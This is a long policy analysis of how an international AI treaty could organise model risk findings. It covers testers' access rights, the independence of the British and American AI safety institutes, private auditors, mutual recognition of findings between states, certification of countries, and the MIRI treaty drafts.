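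Some large developers also accept compulsory checks in principle. *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill before Congress that would require outside assessments of the largest developers every six months. But the assessors would be private bodies licensed by the government, so OpenAI's support does not mean that it would welcome a government laboratory with a veto.

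A treaty would replace voluntary access with a legal right of access. Under the CITES rule, a developer that refused a test would get no risk finding, and without one it could not get a permit to train or sell the model. The riskiest period would be between the signing of the treaty and the passage of national laws, when a worried developer could withdraw from its voluntary agreement. Governments could shorten this period by passing the access law first and the permit law later.

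Candor is harder to require by law. A treaty could follow aviation's example and promise that developers would not be fined solely because they reported a flaw. The flaw would still count in the risk finding, so developers would have some reason not to report it.

### What the legal right would have to contain

A clause giving testers "access to the model" would be too vague. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) lists what outside evaluators need from a developer: technical documents, training data and design methods, records of earlier tests, details of the safeguards, and interviews with staff. The list was written for private auditors but would suit a scientific authority just as well. To assess the most dangerous abilities, testers would also need the deeper access to weights and internal calculations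 that the conditional AI safety treaty calls for.

The right needs a timetable too, because developers have often given outside evaluators very little time. The authority's deadline should pause while the developer withholds the model or other material the authority is entitled to.

Developers have fair reasons to resist an unlimited search of their secrets. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that evaluators write a plan before testing that sets out the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence needed. A developer could object and propose an alternative, and an arbitrator would make the final decision. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar procedure for researchers who want data from online platforms. For a 30-day risk finding, the arbitrator would have to rule within two or three days.

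Even a public auditor with legal powers can fail to get the information it needs. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data about its algorithm. When the state's auditor general asked for that data, the agency did not provide complete and timely answers, which hampered the audits. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. In a CITES-style system, that result would block the permit, so a developer would gain nothing by stalling.

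In return, testers would have to pass security checks and limit what they copy, and they would face penalties for leaks. The treaty should also bar member governments from telling a developer to hide a model from an authority that has a right to test it.

### Independence from the permit office and the companies

The first kind of independence is from the management authority. AISI's parent department also promotes the AI industry. The department renamed the institute in 2025 and, in the same statement, announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). AISI's founding director, Oliver Ilott, later became the department's interim director general for AI, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

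If the department also issued AI permits, AISI's scientists could end up advising their former boss. Britain could avoid this by placing permits in another department, or by making AISI a separate public body like Kew, the scientific authority for plants. Rasser treats building a credible evaluator and giving someone power to act on its findings as separate problems, but his plan would give both jobs to one agency. A single agency would be simpler to run, but officials who wanted a particular outcome could more easily pressure the testers.

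Independence from the companies is harder to achieve because AISI hires from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A tester who hopes to return to one of them has a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues, drawing on work by Bogen and colleagues, point out that evaluators and developers' staff often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which AI risks matter, so a whole team may overlook the same danger without anyone acting dishonestly.

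A ban on hiring from developers would remove much of the expertise that makes the institutes useful. Forensic laboratories use procedures to manage a related problem, which is that even honest examiners can see what they expect to see. An AI authority could similarly hide a model's name from the people who grade its answers, and have a second team with different backgrounds review the choice of tests.

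The removal of Collin Burns shows why the rules on staff need to exist before anyone is hired. The White House removed him because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. A government can reasonably worry about a director who has just left a company he must test. But Hindustan Times reported that some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic had led to the decision. With no published rule, outsiders could not tell whether the White House was preventing a conflict of interest or punishing a company.

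The institutes also depend on developers' tools. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with employee-like access, and disputes over publishing the results soon followed, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A legal right to access would stop a developer from cutting off testers it disliked. But a tester working on a company's servers would still see largely what the company's software shows, so the authority would need to rerun some tests on its own machines, at least for models small enough to fit.

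### Independence from ministers and the security services

Critics of the institutes often cite their name changes first. When Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced AISI's new name, he promised that its work "won't change". In the same announcement, the government dropped bias from the institute's focus and created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. If a treaty's risk findings covered discrimination as well as weapons and hacking, Britain would now need a second scientific authority for that subject.

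This shows that ministers can change the institute's mandate with a speech, but it isn't evidence that they have altered a test result. The new focus on hacking and weapons matches the testing that most AI treaty proposals call for, so the change may even have made the institute more suitable for treaty work.

The American center's two name changes are even weaker evidence of political control, because the latest one left its field of work unchanged. Other events are much stronger evidence, especially that the center lost its directors, stopped issuing public reports and gained an informal line to the White House. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry, according to the Associated Press. There is no public example of this, but outsiders might have noticed one in the reports that officials have stopped.

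Britain's institute is also close to its government. Jade Leung of AISI has a second job as AI adviser, in which she reports directly to the prime minister (UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025)) and helps Britain benefit from AI. The illustrative treaty clause would bar a scientific authority from promoting the industry, so if AISI became that authority, she would probably have to give up one of her jobs.

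AISI can still give ministers unwelcome news. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a letter from the institute warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The letter also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

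This is encouraging, but it is an easy test of independence. Burnham himself asked AISI to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and the letter supported the international agreement on AI he was seeking. A harder test would be a finding against a company that had just promised to build a large data centre in Britain.

The security services bring intelligence that no one else has, but agencies that break into foreign networks may value the abilities that a scientific authority should warn about. They may also prefer to keep a newly found software flaw secret so that they can use it. A treaty could let them supply evidence and test ideas without controlling the finding.

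Security agencies also tend to keep more secret than they need to. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that for decades American export rules published the encryption key length that brought a product under control, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. An AI authority could likewise publish its thresholds, deadlines and results.

### Academies, standards bodies and expert committees

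A national academy of sciences would be better protected from ministers, since its members usually elect one another. But academies mostly gather volunteer experts to write reports, which can take a year or more, and they have no teams ready to test a new model within 30 days. University laboratories could help, but Hatheway warns that academics often rely on AI companies for computing power, which influences the questions they ask.

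A standards body would be good at writing test methods that many laboratories can repeat. The American center already belongs to one, NIST, but the White House still removed the center's director. A standards body's independence, like an institute's, depends on its governing law and on how ministers treat it.

A committee of experts can judge evidence that others collect, as the EU's scientific panel does. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) write that such a body, to be independent, must have the power to make binding decisions, have money that the company funding it cannot take back, control its own membership, and publish its reasons. Both authors sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, so they are describing their own institution. The Board's members can read a disputed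 post themselves, but a committee on AI risk would need a laboratory to judge a model.

Such a committee would be more useful for appeals. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending technical disputes to a panel of evaluators who had no part in the original assessment. They borrow the idea from Britain's financial regulator, which can order an independent expert review of a firm. A developer that thought AISI had misread a test could then get a second opinion from specialists before going to a judge.

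### Private auditors under public supervision

Several American states have begun to build a market in AI auditing. California passed two laws in September 2026, one setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and the other creating a register of auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly audits of catastrophic risk from 2028. Relying on this market would probably delay a treaty at least as long as expanding an existing institute would.

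Private firms can hire faster than governments and can specialise. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit, AVERI, to promote independent AI safety audits. He and more than 30 other specialists have proposed four levels of assurance, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The fourth, "treaty-grade", would be strong enough to support an agreement between states. Even these supporters of private auditing think today's limited testing roughly matches only the first level.

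The biggest problem is who pays the auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the two laws, has warned that auditors sign contracts with the companies they examine, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate bundles of loans and could go to a more compliant competitor if they disliked a rating. The agencies had government approval too, but any penalty for an inaccurate rating was years away, while an agency that refused to give a favorable one lost business at once.

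Fines can be too small to change this. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid $745,000. An AI auditor that approved a dangerous model could likewise lose far less than the public.

Kalkar and colleagues would separate payment from evaluation by paying auditors out of a common fund. An experiment with factory inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, run by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, provides good evidence for this approach. The researchers assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and sometimes checked their work. These auditors reported pollution far more truthfully than auditors whom the factories chose and paid, and the factories they inspected then polluted less. Scholl's comparison is therefore a strong argument against letting developers choose their auditors, but a weaker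 one against using private auditors at all.

Even if auditors were paid fairly, they would lack power over companies. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, argues that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools. One such tool would be a permit that depends on the auditor's findings. Even then, governments would probably hesitate to share secret intelligence about weapons with a dozen competing audit firms.

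### Dividing the work

Public bodies could run some tests and private bodies others. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) compared nine auditing systems, mostly American, in industries such as aviation, nuclear power, accounting and telecommunications. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the possible harm was great, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. They also did more in industries with only a few large companies.

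In aviation, officials help write the tests, gather evidence and judge the results. For radio equipment, where there are many devices and the danger is low, private laboratories do most of the checking and officials supervise them. Stein and colleagues applied the same reasoning to AI.

| Type of examination | Who should mainly do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for severe risks that need access to a model's internals | AI Safety Institute, or experts it appoints | Uncertain risks, sensitive information and few established methods |
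| Standard tests through the interface customers use | Private auditors under public supervision | Cheap, repeatable and less sensitive |
| Security audits | Private auditors, with public bodies handling the most sensitive parts | Other industries have mature methods |
| Audits of a company's risk management | Private auditors under public supervision | Mostly a review of documents and procedures |

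The study describes who does the work in each industry, but it did not measure which arrangement prevents more harm. Public regulators can also have less control than they appear to. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019.

Staff size is another reason to share the work. Stein and colleagues estimated that a country with an AI industry as large as America's would need hundreds of public staff for AI auditing. They scaled up the staff of other regulators to match the AI industry's revenue, which gave 600 to 900 people based on aviation and 100 to 200 based on medical devices. They call this a rough first estimate, and the industry has grown a great deal since 2024. AISI's technical staff would fall near the low end of these estimates, and the American center's well below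 them.

Under a treaty, AISI could do the tests that need inside access, read the private auditors' reports, and sign a single risk finding. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a similar arrangement for Britain's market, in which AISI would help set the requirements and the national accreditation service would certify firms that met them. They acknowledge that ministers would have to widen AISI's mandate, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. A busy institute might also accept the auditors' reports without checking them. To prevent this, the law could require it to repeat a random sample of the auditors' tests.

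Under this division, AISI would be a sensible choice once a law gave it a right of access and protected its findings. The American center would currently be a poor choice. Rasser agrees with critics that it is too exposed to politics, but sees this as a reason for Congress to protect it by law. Protecting the center is more practical than replacing it, since a new agency under the same president would face the same pressure with less experience.

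### Safeguards and what they would cost

Supporters of public institutes and supporters of outside auditors propose many of the same protections. None is free.

| Safeguard | Who proposes it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms for leaders | Rasser | A weak director is harder to replace |
| Protected budget | Rasser; Yoshino and Lemos | Legislators have less power to punish waste or move money in an emergency |
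| Control over its own membership | Yoshino and Lemos | Members may choose people who think as they do |
| Written findings with reasons | Rasser; Kalkar and colleagues | Slower work, more lawsuits and some risk of helping attackers |
| Public reply to advice that officials do not follow | Yoshino and Lemos, for companies | Slower decisions and public quarrels |
| Common fund to pay auditors | Kalkar and colleagues | A levy on companies, and an administrator whom they may lobby |

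Fixed terms and a protected budget would have addressed the most visible American problems. A director with a five-year term, whom the president could dismiss only for misconduct, would have been much harder to remove after four days. But a protected budget is legally safer, because the Supreme Court has been allowing presidents more freedom to dismiss agency heads, and Congress could not be sure that a limit on dismissal would survive.

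A scientific authority can publish its reasons without publishing its full report. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and the supervising body, the relevant parts to anyone settling a dispute, and a short statement of the result and its limits to the public. The developer's rivals and potential attackers would learn little from the statement. The public would have to trust that it was fair, so an appeal panel should be able to compare it with the full report.

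The duty to explain would fall on the management authority. In a strict CITES system, it would have to explain only why it had refused a permit after a favourable finding. The explanation would matter much more if the treaty let ministers override the scientists. But having to explain an override would also give ministers a reason to press the scientists to change their conclusion before signing the finding. The scientific authority should therefore record every contact with ministers, permit officials and the developer while it prepares a finding, and give that record to the appeal panel.

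## How states would accept and check each other's findings

Even a well-protected scientific authority can make mistakes, and most of the people a dangerous model could harm live in other countries. The United States and China produce nearly all of the strongest models. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 credited the United States with 59 notable models and China with 35, according to Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* (2026). If a criminal used an American model to shut down a hospital in Nairobi, Kenya would be harmed by a model whose release no Kenyan official had approved.

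CITES leaves most findings to the exporting state, which has some reason to be careful because overhunting would deplete its own wildlife. An AI company's home state has less reason to be careful, since it gets many of the jobs and much of the tax revenue while the damage could happen anywhere. Other governments could accept its findings on agreed conditions, ask an outside body to certify its whole system for making them, or insist that an international agency make the decision.

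### Why a foreign institute may be unable to repeat a test

Scientists who doubt a result can usually repeat the experiment, but Canada's institute could not easily do that with an unreleased American model. The deepest tests require the model's weights, which the developer guards as its most valuable secret, and every extra copy is another target for thieves. The developer could let Canadian testers work on its own servers instead, but American officials could ask for them to be excluded, as they did with Britain's AISI in September 2026.

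Testers may also need a security clearance, because showing foreigners a test based on secret intelligence could reveal how American spies obtained the intelligence. The United States might find a way around this with Canada, since the two already share a lot of intelligence, but probably not with Kenya or Brazil.

Some test materials are dangerous in themselves, because questions that reveal whether a model can help make a virus could also help someone make one. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive biological, chemical and hacking data, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That is sensible, but a foreign scientist may then know how a test worked and still be unable to run it.

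Two laboratories with full access can also get different results from the same model. When the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested a model together in late 2024, they recorded settings such as the randomness and maximum length of its answers. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains that these records let the institutes discuss how differences in method had affected the results. Without such records, Canada could not tell whether an American result differed from its own because of a different setting, a mistake or political pressure.

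States can check each other's findings more easily once a model is released, as the joint British and American study of Kimi K3 showed, but by then the permit has already taken effect.

### Mutual recognition, step by step

Under mutual recognition, states agree to accept each other's findings without repeating the work. OECD members have had a similar arrangement for chemicals since 1981. They accept each other's safety data on pesticides and industrial chemicals if the laboratory followed shared test guidelines and rules of good practice. Government inspectors check the laboratories. This arrangement spares manufacturers from repeating the same animal experiments for every country, but each government still decides for itself whether to allow a chemical.

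An AI agreement could likewise require states to accept each other's evidence but not each other's conclusions. Canada might accept that a model failed an American hacking test 500 times in a row but disagree that the remaining risk was acceptable. This would be easier to negotiate than an agreement that also covered conclusions, because the two governments would not need the same risk limit. Accepting the conclusions as well would save more work, and a country without testers may have little choice but to do so.

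Suppose Halden, the invented company in the permit example, has a favourable finding at home and wants to sell its model in Canada. Before Canada could rely on that finding, the two countries would have to agree on which harms to test for, what access testers get, how many attempts they make and how much computation the model may use.

Canadian staff would then join the home institute in testing a few models. Joint tests would show whether the other side's testers are competent and whether the same method gives both teams the same answer. If Halden would not let its weights leave the country, the Canadians could work in the home institute's secure rooms or send tests for the institute's staff to run.

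The home institute could also give Canada a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code calculated from the file. Any change to the file would change the code, so Canada could use the code to check that two reports concern the same weights without seeing the weights. The code would not prove that Halden's customers were using that model, so someone would still have to inspect the company's servers.

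After these preparations, the home institute would send Canada a report on each model. It should give the version tested, which safeguards were on, the number of attempts and failures, anything the testers could not examine, and any disagreement among them. Cleared Canadian officials could read the secret parts, and the public could read a summary. The American center, which stopped publishing its assessments of individual models in June 2026, would have to resume publishing them or share them privately.

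Canada would also need the right to question the report. It might ask why the testers stopped after 500 attempts, or request another run with more computation. If the home institute did not answer within, say, ten days, Canada could suspend recognition for that model. CITES has a similar but slower check, the Review of Significant Trade.

A government's right to ask questions is weak unless it can act on a bad answer. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from aviation. In 2015 a Russian charter flight crashed in the Sinai desert soon after leaving Sharm el-Sheikh, and Britain stopped all flights to and from the resort's airport. Britain made that decision itself, within a system of shared international standards, and other countries could consider it when making their own.

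### How much checking is enough

A government could misuse its right to object, perhaps by demanding repeated tests of a model that competes with a local company's. For this reason, the International Electrotechnical Commission, whose members certify electrical equipment, forbids duplicate testing and has its certifying bodies review one another's work instead.

Duplicate tests would also create many more false alarms. The hypothetical test in the earlier example wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless models. If ten countries each ran a test this accurate, their errors were independent, and any one country could block a worldwide release, about 65 percent of harmless models would be blocked.

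Forbidding all repeat tests would be unwise. If two countries tested each model and either could block it, 4 percent of dangerous models would get through instead of 20 percent, but false alarms would rise from 10 to 19 percent. The gain would be smaller if a model could recognise both tests. One independent repeat for the most powerful models, and none for the rest, seems a reasonable compromise.

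Other governments could check the remaining findings at random. Suppose an institute issues 20 findings a year and its partners repeat four of them. If ministers had softened five of the 20, the partners would have about a 72 percent chance of repeating at least one of the five. If ministers had softened only one, to help a favoured company, the chance would be 20 percent. Partners should therefore be able to choose some of the models they check, starting with those from politically connected developers.

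Mutual recognition also gives developers a reason to move to the country with the most lenient institute, since its approval would let them sell in every other market. Governments that certify the security of computer products, such as firewalls, limit this risk by recognising most foreign certificates only up to a modest level of testing. An AI agreement would probably start just as cautiously, with routine tests. Tests for biological weapons and hacking would come later, although a second opinion matters most for these.

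### What the network of institutes has achieved

The institutes already have a body in which they could agree on how to accept and check each other's findings. Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China and India are not members, although India has an institute.

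The network has published three joint testing exercises.

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| October and November 2024 | One model's performance in mathematics, reading and general knowledge | The US, the UK and Singapore |
| Published in February 2025 | How well models follow safety rules in different languages, and cybersecurity | Singapore, Japan and the UK led the language tests, with most other members |
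| July 2025 | Whether AI agents leak private information, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks | Singapore and the UK led, with every other member except the US |

The institutes deliberately kept the first exercise simple. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had already published, so nobody had to negotiate access. They ran ordinary public tests on two software platforms, one of them AISI's Inspect, partly to learn how to make such tools work together.

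The second was more useful to countries where English is not the main language. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the aim as building a shared, better way to test models in many languages. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili, and testers who work only in English might miss the failure.

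The third exercise came closest to the work of a treaty authority. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that the tests for fraud and information leaks covered nine languages. Two models acted as agents, and their behaviour was judged by two other models and then by people. The institutes were mainly studying how to test agents, not whether these agents were safe, so the exercise produced no verdict for governments to accept or reject.

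There may not have been a fourth exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a November 2026 paper that examined every member's role in the first three, found none. No American team took part in the third, which is a serious weakness for mutual recognition because most of the developers whose models other members would want to check are based in the United States.

The network has made better progress on methods. In February 2026 its members listed the points they agreed on, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report each evaluation separately. The members had not agreed on what information evaluators should share or how flexible a standard report form should be. They would have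 to settle both questions before one institute could rely on another's reports.

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document. It advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable, getting a model to perform at its best and keeping good records. Mutual recognition requires these common methods. But the guidance does not cover how much risk is acceptable, and no network rule obliges a member to accept another's findings or answer its questions.

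### States without an institute

Most countries have no AI Safety Institute and could not staff one quickly. They could accept the findings of countries that do, as some members of the computer security arrangement accept foreign certificates without issuing any. This requires almost no resources, but a government with nobody who can critically assess a test report would gain little from a right to query it.

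Ziosi and colleagues have suggested regional institutes, which neighbouring countries could share. East African governments already share an agency that helps them oversee aviation safety, because few could employ enough specialists alone. An AI institute with the same budget as Canada's, about C$10 million a year, would cost eight governments about C$1.25 million each per year if they split it equally. It could not examine every large model, but it could review other institutes' reports and repeat a few tests.

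A regional institute could also do work that the larger ones do badly. East African testers would be much better placed to test whether a model gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili or Amharic. Their results would be useful to the British and American institutes, which might then be more willing to share their own.

Bargaining power is another advantage. A developer could ignore a small country that refused its model, but would find it harder to ignore a bloc with 300 million people. The governments would have to agree in advance to act together on the institute's findings, which is difficult if one of them hopes to attract a new data centre.

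Countries could also borrow expertise. An established institute could lend staff for a year or train visitors in its laboratory. Trager and colleagues suggest that an international organisation could monitor companies directly for developing countries that asked it to, so that each would not have to build its own team. France's institute advises evaluators with little money to first identify the decision a test will inform, and to begin with quick tests that show whether a longer one is worthwhile.

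But a regional institute that relied on the United States for money, training and access to American models might hesitate to challenge an American finding. Its staff might also never learn to look for risks that their trainers had missed. Even Britain, which has far more testers than any such institute would have, lost access to new American models for weeks.

The pressure would ease if several donors paid into a common fund for five or ten years, because no single government could then cut off the institute's funding after an unwelcome report. The institute should also hire from several countries and choose its own tests. To get access to an unreleased model, it would still need a treaty right that the home state could not suspend at will.

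Some governments may look to China instead. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) reports that Ethiopia is a founding member of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Neighbouring Kenya belongs to the network of institutes. A country that took its models, training and safety advice from Beijing would have the same problem with Chinese findings. An East African institute funded and staffed by both sides would be better placed, if they agreed to it.

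### Certifying countries instead of models

Trager and colleagues propose certifying whole countries, which would remove much of the need to check individual findings. Under their plan, an International AI Organization would set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI and certify the countries that met them. National regulators would still license and inspect the companies. One possible standard would require each country to license the development and deployment of models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent chips to an unlicensed developer.

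The certificate would cover both a country's laws and how well it applies them. Trager and colleagues take this idea from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, which judges countries on their legislation and on 11 practical outcomes. An AI organisation could likewise read a sample of risk findings, count the testers and ask how often ministers had overruled them. Such a review would have a good chance of exposing a country like Cambodia, which has a top CITES grade despite its weak findings.

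Certified states would enforce the standards by refusing AI products from uncertified countries, including goods whose supply chains use AI from those countries. They could also stop selling those countries advanced chips. Aviation already works roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can ban the airlines of a country that falls short. Ports can also turn away or detain ships from countries that do not meet international maritime standards.

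Governments often leave it to others to punish rule-breakers, because sanctions are expensive for both sides. Trager and colleagues would address this by making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A government that kept buying from an uncertified country could then lose its own certificate. They acknowledge that this stricter version would be harder to launch and might unravel if a large market left.

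Countries with leading AI companies might prefer this plan to international inspections, because their own regulators would handle the companies' secrets. Trager and colleagues note a widespread belief that some states used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. Countries without such companies would worry more about being shut out of decisions. The organisation could reserve board seats for the most advanced states, as the IAEA does, but it would need enough other members on the board for its standards to seem fair.

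The import ban would be hard to apply as broadly as the plan describes. An engineer might use an uncertified country's model to design one part of a car, and a customs officer looking at the finished car could not tell. Limiting the ban to models, cloud services and chips would make it weaker but much more practical.

Withdrawing certification is also a blunt response to one bad finding. A country with good laws and capable testers might still approve a dangerous model because its president insisted. Withdrawing the country's certificate would disrupt trade in hundreds of harmless products, so the organisation would probably hesitate, and the model might spread in the meantime. Other states would still need the right to question a particular finding and keep that model out.

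### A standards body without a treaty

Trager (2026) returned to the idea in Foreign Affairs on 3 December, with a version that governments could set up faster. He sees little hope that China and the United States will soon agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, and he proposes a standard-setting body that a summit or ministerial declaration could create within months. The G7 founded the FATF in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit statement, and about 200 jurisdictions have since committed to its standards.

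The new body would certify countries that met its standards, publicly name those that did not, and ask members to trade AI technology only with certified countries. It would get its information from cloud providers and from agreements under which leading developers shared data directly, and would not send inspectors into companies. Members could require outside safety evaluations, ban the deployment of models that pose serious biological risks, and insist that people closely supervise, and be able to stop, any AI that develops its own successors.

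It would be easy to see whether a country had adopted the standards, as Trager argues, because laws and executive orders are public. Half a century of CITES has shown that the work done under such laws is harder to see. Data from cloud providers would help identify large training runs but would not reveal whether a national institute had examined the resulting model properly.

He expects Washington and Beijing to join, especially if their trading partners do. Those partners have some leverage because the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-making machines, Germany supplies optical equipment, South Korea makes memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan provide essential materials. But these governments also depend on American military protection or the Chinese market, and would need to act together to pressure either power.

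The FATF's record suggests how hard that would be. Banks avoid countries on its blacklist largely because they fear losing access to the dollar, so American power has helped enforce the rules. When the FATF assessed the United States itself in 2016, it found serious gaps in the rules on identifying who owns a company, but never put the country on either of its public lists. An AI body would face this problem from the start, because its most important task would be to judge the United States and China.

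### Drafts that give the decision to an international agency

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, propose taking the most important decisions away from national authorities. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), calls for a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and limit retraining of existing models to 10²³ FLOP.

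Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, but smaller runs would not. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10²² operations. To get approval, a developer would have to show its training code and data to the coalition's technical body and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before training began. If the technical body later saw worrying abilities or behaviour, it could order the developer to pause until it judged the run safe.

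Halden's planned run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be 300 times the limit above which training is banned, so even the most favourable risk finding could not lead to a permit. Scher and colleagues chose the limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement and suggest building up to it in stages.

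*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an earlier, more multilateral version also written by MIRI researchers. The draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency, whose members would each have one vote at a yearly conference. A council of 15 states would oversee the agency's technical staff, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states elected from different regions. In the later version, only the United States and China would sit on the council at first, and each could veto the technical body's decisions.

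The two versions also differ on what happens if the agency does not respond. Under *Article IV* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a developer could go ahead after 30 days without a response, although the agency could extend the deadline as often as it liked. The later version requires written approval, which is closer to CITES. It also lets either power block the other's companies for reasons unrelated to safety. The threat of retaliation might keep both reasonable in normal times, but not during a trade war.

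Under both drafts, the same international organisation would make the finding and the decision, and its member governments could overrule it. The conditional AI safety treaty would instead have a network of institutes make the finding and leave enforcement to governments. The main approaches divide the work as follows.

| Approach | Who judges a model | What other states can do | What is left for national bodies |
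|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | Home state's scientific authority | Query the finding, or suspend recognition | Almost everything |
| Certification of countries | Home state's regulators | Restrict trade if the country loses its certificate | Licensing, testing and inspection under international standards |
| Earlier MIRI draft | International agency | Vote at the conference and in council elections | Local enforcement and reports to the agency |
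| Later MIRI draft | Coalition's technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Little, unless they join the council | Finding chips, monitoring researchers and punishing violations |

The later draft would still require each government, within 120 days, to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, move it to a declared site and register it. Each government would also have to create or empower a domestic agency to explain the limits on AI research to scientists, penalise those who broke them, and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. This agency would resemble a management authority without the power to grant permits. AI Safety Institutes would have no defined role, though their staff could be useful as inspectors or on the technical body.

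An international agency would partly solve the problem of biased findings, because no home state could quietly approve its favourite company. Other states would have to trust the agency, often without seeing its evidence. The earlier draft would keep information about declared runs secret unless the agency found a violation, while the later one would share it with the United States and China. Kenya would therefore learn less about an approved model than from a good mutual recognition agreement.

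Developers and their governments would object even more strongly to showing training code to an organisation whose staff included foreign rivals. To address this objection, the later draft forbids inspectors to remove data from the site. But some of the most valuable ideas in AI are short enough for an inspector to memorise.

### The September 2026 statement

On 21 September 2026, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly's annual debate, the governments of 20 countries and the European Commission called for an international institution. The countries include Norway, Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 signatures because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Enikos' *AI*, a Greek news report, mistakenly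 counts 22 countries.

The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

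This is much weaker than the MIRI drafts. Governments that met after a model crossed a threshold might agree to do nothing, and the statement does not call for a pause in AI development. It also leaves open what the institution would look like. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico that he would prefer something like the IAEA within the UN, but did not want to insist on the UN in case that put some countries off. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 would take up the idea.

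The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and India did not sign. Only five of the ten members of the institutes' network are on the original list. Trager's plan depends on the leverage of the countries that supply chips. Two of them, the Netherlands and Germany, signed, but the three in Asia did not. Other leaders can still add their names, and Britain's prime minister has since called for an international agreement of his own. Without more of the chip-making countries, the group could write standards but would have trouble making the United States or China follow them.

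### What the UN scientific panel could add

Any of these arrangements would need a source of scientific advice that neither the United States nor China controls. One candidate is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits once a year, without telling governments what to do.

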